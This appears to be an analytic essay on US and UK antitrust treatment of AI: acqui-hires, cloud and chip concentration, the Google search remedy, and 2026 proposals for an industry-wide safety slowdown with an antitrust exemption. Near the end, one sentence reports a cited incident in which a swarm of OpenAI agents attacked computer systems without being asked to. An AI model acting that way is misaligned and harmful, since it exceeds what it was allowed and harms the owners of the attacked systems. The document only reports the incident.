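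The second requirement is difficult because a startup may have little revenue and no meaningful market share. The National Association of Attorneys General explains that a startup's importance may lie in what its staff could build later. In 2024 the British competition authority, the CMA, reviewed the Inflection deal and decided that hiring the team and licensing the technology together counted as a merger under UK law, which defines mergers more broadly than US law does. But it cleared the deal, finding that Inflection was unlikely to become a significant competitor alone because its user base had stagnated and it would have struggled to raise enough money, according to *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025). The decision supports Kanter on the form of such deals but favors Microsoft on the likely harm from this one.

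Kanter also told the Financial Times that the Division was looking for decisions in which companies cared less about profit and were "more looking at the competitive consequence". Suppose a team is worth $400 million to a buyer for the work it will do, but the buyer pays $650 million. It may have paid the extra $250 million to remove a rival, or because it was in a hurry and other firms were bidding for the same people. The Division couldn't tell which from the price alone, so it would need internal documents or evidence that the buyer left the team idle. Section 7 doesn't require a bad motive, however, since a deal can be profitable in itself and still lessen competition.

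### The case for letting such deals go ahead

Defenders of partnerships say these deals create competitors. Training a large model costs more than most startups can raise from ordinary investors, and Microsoft's investment of more than $13 billion helped OpenAI become a serious challenger to Google. Acqui-hires can also encourage new companies, because people are more willing to fund or join a startup if they can expect to get something back when it fails to grow. Caminade and colleagues, who are economic consultants, cite research by Brian Broughman, Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein, who found that investors in Inflection were well compensated and who warned that closer scrutiny could reduce investment in innovation.

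This is a good argument for allowing some of these deals, but it doesn't show that a startup needed to take money from a company that already dominated a neighboring market, or to accept terms that tied it to that company. The argument is also weaker for acqui-hires, which may remove a working competitor that a partnership can leave in place. Investors can lose money too. According to a press report that Caminade and colleagues cite, Prompt AI's investors did not fully recover their money after Apple hired from the company in 2025.

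### Who investigated Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia

Kanter largely lacked the authority to test his argument on the best-known deals. In January 2024 he told a conference in Brussels that the Division had AI investigations under way, without naming companies. At the time the Division and the FTC were in dispute over which of them would investigate Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Investigates AI Competition, Eyes Microsoft’s OpenAI Deal* (2024). The Division had a historical claim because it had brought the Microsoft case of the 1990s, but the FTC had just opened a study of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership and of Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic.

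In early June, the agencies agreed that the FTC would handle Microsoft and OpenAI and the Division would handle the chipmaker Nvidia, PYMNTS reported, citing people familiar with the agreement. Kanter's remarks about form and substance, which appeared the same week, described how he read the law, but any case over Inflection or OpenAI would have fallen to Khan's FTC.

In July 2024 Kanter and Khan signed a joint statement on AI with the heads of the CMA and of the European Commission's competition department. They warned about concentrated control of chips, data, computing power and expertise. They also warned that large firms might use partnerships to co-opt rivals or steer their development, though they accepted that some partnerships may be harmless. They favored fair dealing, products that work with one another, and a choice of suppliers. The statement imposed no new duties, and each authority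 remained bound by its own law.

FTC staff published their findings on the partnerships in January 2025, a month after Kanter left. They reported that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue or equity and some rights of consultation or control, and that the startups had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff thought these arrangements could make it harder for a startup to switch providers and could give its partner sensitive information, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

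Britain's CMA decided between September 2024 and March 2025 that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI did not qualify for merger review. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control of it. A partnership's legal form could thus still determine whether an authority examined its effects, which Kanter wanted to avoid.

The Division itself ran the Nvidia inquiry. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the Division had subpoenaed Nvidia, but the company said it had received no subpoena. Kanter left office in December without suing Nvidia. A year later, Nvidia made an acqui-hire, taking key employees and a nonexclusive license from the AI chip designer Groq in a deal worth about $20 billion. The parties apparently made no premerger filing, according to HSF Kramer.

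In August 2025 Kanter, by then a private citizen, argued against billion-dollar acqui-hires in the Financial Times. His Republican successors shared much of his suspicion. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who had replaced Khan as chair of the FTC, said that the agency was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work" and might issue guidance, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026). Omar Assefi, the Division's acting head, called such deals a "red flag", as the International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Antitrust* reports.

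## What critics and supporters answered, and the evidence since 2024

Kanter's critics mostly accepted that the antitrust laws cover AI. They doubted that a few large technology companies were about to control it, and they worried that enforcers would do damage by acting too soon. His supporters thought the danger already existed in cloud computing and chips.

### The critics' case

When the Division invited comments on competition in AI, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) quoted Kanter's Stanford warning about data, computing power and network effects. It replied that people had once called Google's "data monopoly" unassailable too, and then the little-known OpenAI built the first hugely popular chatbot. In April 2023 ChatGPT reportedly had 206.7 million unique visitors, against 19.5 million for Google's Bard. Meta had perhaps the world's largest collection of real chats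 and had worked on chatbots for years, but it did not produce the breakthrough.

ICLE accepted that data can help a company that is already ahead. When users of the writing tool Grammarly correct its suggestions, for example, the suggestions improve for everyone. But ICLE found few studies measuring how much this matters, and noted that the two cited in the Furman report, an influential review for the British government, contradicted each other. It also argued that because a firm can use data to improve its product or lower its price, enforcers who treat data as a barrier to entry may end up treating better products as a problem.

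That is a good reason not to punish a company merely for having data. It is a weaker objection to Kanter's position, since section 2 would still have required the Division to prove that a firm had shut out rivals. ICLE's point about markets is harder for him to answer. AI products may compete with products that don't use AI, so a company with most of the chatbot business might have little power over people who can use a search engine instead. In 2024, Google and Meta were also challengers in chatbots. If enforcers had discouraged them from launching AI products or working with startups, OpenAI would have faced less competition.

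OpenAI is a weaker example of a startup beating the giants than these figures suggest, because it relied on Microsoft's money and cloud services. In 2025, after Kanter had left office, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute argued in the wider debate over AI policy that antitrust action on AI was premature.

### The supporters' case

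Among the groups that favored action, the Open Markets Institute, which had hosted Kanter's Press Club speech, was the closest to him. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, focused on computing power. Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, and the American Economic Liberties Project in Washington also wanted tougher enforcement against large technology companies. Their case was general, and most of it did not depend on anything Kanter had said.

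Their best argument is that a popular chatbot doesn't make its developer independent. Even a startup with the best model may depend on a competitor's cloud, and that competitor decides how much capacity the startup gets next year. ICLE's visitor figures don't measure this dependence. Open Markets therefore wanted rules requiring cloud companies to treat their customers equally, and favored separating cloud businesses from their parent companies.

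This argument needs evidence that cloud companies misuse their position. A cloud company earns money when its customers grow, so it may have good reasons to treat a customer well even if that customer is a rival.

### Competition among models

The evidence since 2024 on AI models favors the critics. In mid-2024 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made the strongest closed models, while Meta was the leading American maker of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still lead in late 2026. Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, also counts Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among the leading companies. SpaceXAI's AI business began in 2023 as the startup xAI.

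Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He saw no concentration problem because the labs kept overtaking one another. The competition among them is real, but it doesn't show that another company could join them. Musk could raise billions of dollars for xAI, but few founders can.

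Google's recovery also weakens ICLE's best example. Google reported that Gemini, Bard's successor, had 650 million monthly users by October 2025. Google could offer Gemini to people who already used its search engine, phones and email, which is the kind of advantage Kanter feared. But Google also employs many leading researchers and designs its own chips, so it is hard to tell how much its data contributed.

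Susan Athey, the Division's former chief economist, had suggested in an interview quoted by ICLE that two or three open models of high enough quality "could be enough to constrain" companies that sell access to closed models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. Chinese developers have since made most of the strongest open-weight models, though these remain behind the best closed ones. The Chinese models give many customers a cheaper choice, but they are less useful to customers who need the best model or cannot use Chinese software for security reasons.

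### Concentration in chips and cloud computing

Kanter's worry about scarce inputs has more support. Nvidia already dominated the market for AI chips in mid-2024. Its data center revenue then nearly doubled, from $26.3 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2024 to $51.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Nvidia may have earned those sales by making the best chips, and the figures don't show that it shut anyone out. But years of software written for its chips make it costly for customers to switch.

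Nvidia's largest customers have found some alternatives to its chips. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to one million of Google's own AI chips, and OpenAI agreed to buy large numbers of chips from AMD. Anthropic's deal reduced its need for Nvidia but made it more dependent on Google, which develops competing AI models.

Something similar happened in cloud computing. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. That October OpenAI promised to spend another $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and a few days later it agreed to spend $38 billion on Amazon's. In November Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. Oracle and CoreWeave, a younger cloud company, also won large contracts from AI developers, so the market was not closed to other providers. New AI companies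 have much less bargaining power than OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now big enough to negotiate with several suppliers.

Kanter and ICLE can therefore both be partly right. Startups have competed successfully in AI models while depending on a small group of large firms for the computing hardware.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

People who want enforcers to wait often cite error costs. A court can stop conduct that would have helped customers, or it can allow conduct that harms them. Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who soon became a judge, argued in 1984 that stopping helpful conduct is usually the worse mistake. He thought such a ruling can discourage useful conduct across the economy for years, while a court's failure to stop a monopoly is eventually corrected by new competitors attracted by its high profits.

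An invented example shows how much depends on that last step. An agency reviewing a deal between a large company and an AI startup estimates a 20 percent chance that the deal will remove a future rival and cost customers $5 billion, and an 80 percent chance that it will bring them $1 billion in benefits. The expected harm is $1 billion and the expected benefit is $800 million, so the agency should block the deal. If new competitors would arrive quickly enough to halve the harm, the expected harm falls to $500 million and the agency should allow the deal.

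Kanter rejected the assumption that such competitors would arrive in time. In his farewell address, he said officials had deliberately underenforced the law because of "a theory that monopoly power would always fix itself". He blamed academics who he said had "radicalized institutions" in the name of error costs, and the Chicago School, a group of scholars skeptical of antitrust intervention. He cited economic inequality and a shrinking middle class as evidence that the theory had failed.

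Inequality has many other causes, and Easterbrook's argument requires only that enough monopolies disappear quickly, not that all of them do. Google's long dominance in search is better evidence for Kanter, because a decade of high profits had not attracted a rival that could threaten it. ICLE urged caution on the narrower ground that nobody yet understood AI markets well enough to predict them. Barnett (2026) takes the title of *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy* from a story in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

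Kanter also gave a reason to act that might appeal to people who dislike regulation. He cited Robert Jackson, who led the Division in the late 1930s and thought the country had to choose between strong antitrust enforcement and more government control of business. Kanter agreed that regulating competition was better than regulating monopolies. His successor, Gail Slater, took a similar view of AI, saying that antitrust was a better tool than early regulation, which could hurt a young industry (Vasant, 2025, *US DOJ's Slater warns against regulating AI, says antitrust is better tool*).

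### The Google search remedy

The Google search case tested these arguments in practice. In November 2024, a month before Kanter left, the Division asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and share search data with competitors. Its proposals on AI would have made Google give up its stakes in Anthropic and other AI companies that might compete with its search engine, and barred it from using its control of Android phones to favor its own AI products. They would also have let publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI training and AI summaries without disappearing from its search results.

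In March 2025, under the Trump administration, the Division dropped its proposal to force Google to sell its AI stakes and asked instead for advance notice of the company's future AI investments. It said evidence from AI companies had persuaded it that a ban could have unintended consequences. Anthropic had objected that a forced sale would hurt it. The proposal was the kind of mistake described in error-cost arguments, since it was meant to help Google's young rivals but would have taken an investor away from one of them. However, affected companies had a chance to object, so the Division discovered the problem before the order took effect.

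In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome and let it keep paying Apple and others to feature its search engine. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, because people were asking chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine. He thought well-funded AI companies were in a better position to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in years, which made him cautious about stronger remedies.

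AI was also a reason Mehta extended the order. He barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app as well as for search, so it could not use the same contracts to win the next market. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which may include AI companies. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

Critics of early action can fairly say that ChatGPT did more to challenge Google than the first four years of the lawsuit did. But Mehta's restraint also rested on a prediction that chatbots would keep up the pressure. If Google comes to dominate AI search as well, waiting will have been a mistake. The court's ban on exclusive Gemini deals, a modest rule imposed while several companies were still competing, comes closest to what Kanter recommended in his Financial Times interview.

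### The argument for national champions

Large technology companies also argue for restraint by saying that the United States needs them at full strength to stay ahead of China. Slater described companies that called themselves "de facto, quasi national champions" in the AI race and thought the government should not apply the antitrust laws to them now. PYMNTS quotes her reply that this is "not a defense in the antitrust laws". MLex summarized her position in the headline *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms*.

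Kanter's account of the Division's history in his farewell address suggests an answer. He said that the great monopoly cases of Jackson's era had helped restore a competitive economy, and that rapid innovation had then fueled thirty years of growth. One of those cases was against Alcoa, for decades the only American producer of new aluminum. During the Second World War, the country badly needed the metal for warplanes, and the government had to pay for new plants. It later sold many of them to Alcoa's rivals, Reynolds and Kaiser. The example supports Kanter's view that relying on one national supplier can be a weakness. It also shows that a lawsuit may not be enough, because public money built the plants that made competition possible.

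The strongest reply to Kanter is that training the best models is so expensive that splitting or restricting the leading firms could leave none of them able to keep up with China. That might justify allowing large companies, but it doesn't require letting them exclude one another. Assefi, the Division's acting head after Slater, tried to make this distinction in April 2026. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" without companies breaking the law on sharing information and working together.

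### The request for an antitrust exemption

Safety raises a different problem, because companies may need to cooperate to achieve it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in 2024 that the country could have both competition and safety, with companies competing for customers while working together on safety standards under public supervision. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss a more ambitious form of cooperation, a joint slowdown. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent it.

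In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and accepted that some of this would be "legally challenging". Huamani reports that he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations.

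AI companies face the same problem as the two landlords in the example. A company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, but nobody falls behind if they all slow down together. Amodei sees this as the reason the companies need to coordinate, while an antitrust lawyer sees it as the reason the law forbids rivals to do so, since they could use the same agreement to save money on research and keep prices up.

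Within days, Ferguson, the FTC chair, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the rules would keep out newcomers while the exemption freed the established firms from competing with each other. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that others in the administration shared his suspicion. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Earlier in the year, other senators had secured a narrow one in a version of the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

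Some of Kanter's natural allies were as hostile as the Republicans. Daniel Hanley, who has worked at the Open Markets Institute, and Arnav Rao called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed their own way to structure safety talks (Hanley and Rao 2026, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*).

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They said that the companies had already made an illegal agreement when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They argued that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The claim is difficult to sustain because supporting a proposal in public is not necessarily a commitment to carry it out, and Amodei had said that the government would need to permit the discussions. The subscribers did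 not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules.

Lawyers disagree about how much the companies could do without an exemption. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one to begin safety work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Much depends on the kind of cooperation. Companies that warn each other about a dangerous flaw can still compete on everything else, but companies that agree to hold back stronger models for six months would give up some competition.

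Safety may not be a legal excuse for the second kind of agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as a reason agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition.

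Most of the Chamber's experts, whom it did not name, opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Division tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would let enforcers approve a narrow safety project without changing the law for everyone, but it would give companies less protection than an exemption because private plaintiffs could still sue.

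Congress could also limit the pace of AI by law, so that companies would not have to agree with each other. Amodei (2026) proposed such a law in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with required testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also described a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices because recruits and customers prefer them. Competition would then help safety, although he admitted that commercial pressure can also push companies to take more risks. A law would remove most of the antitrust problem, but it would not resolve Ferguson's worry that expensive rules favor the companies that can already afford them.
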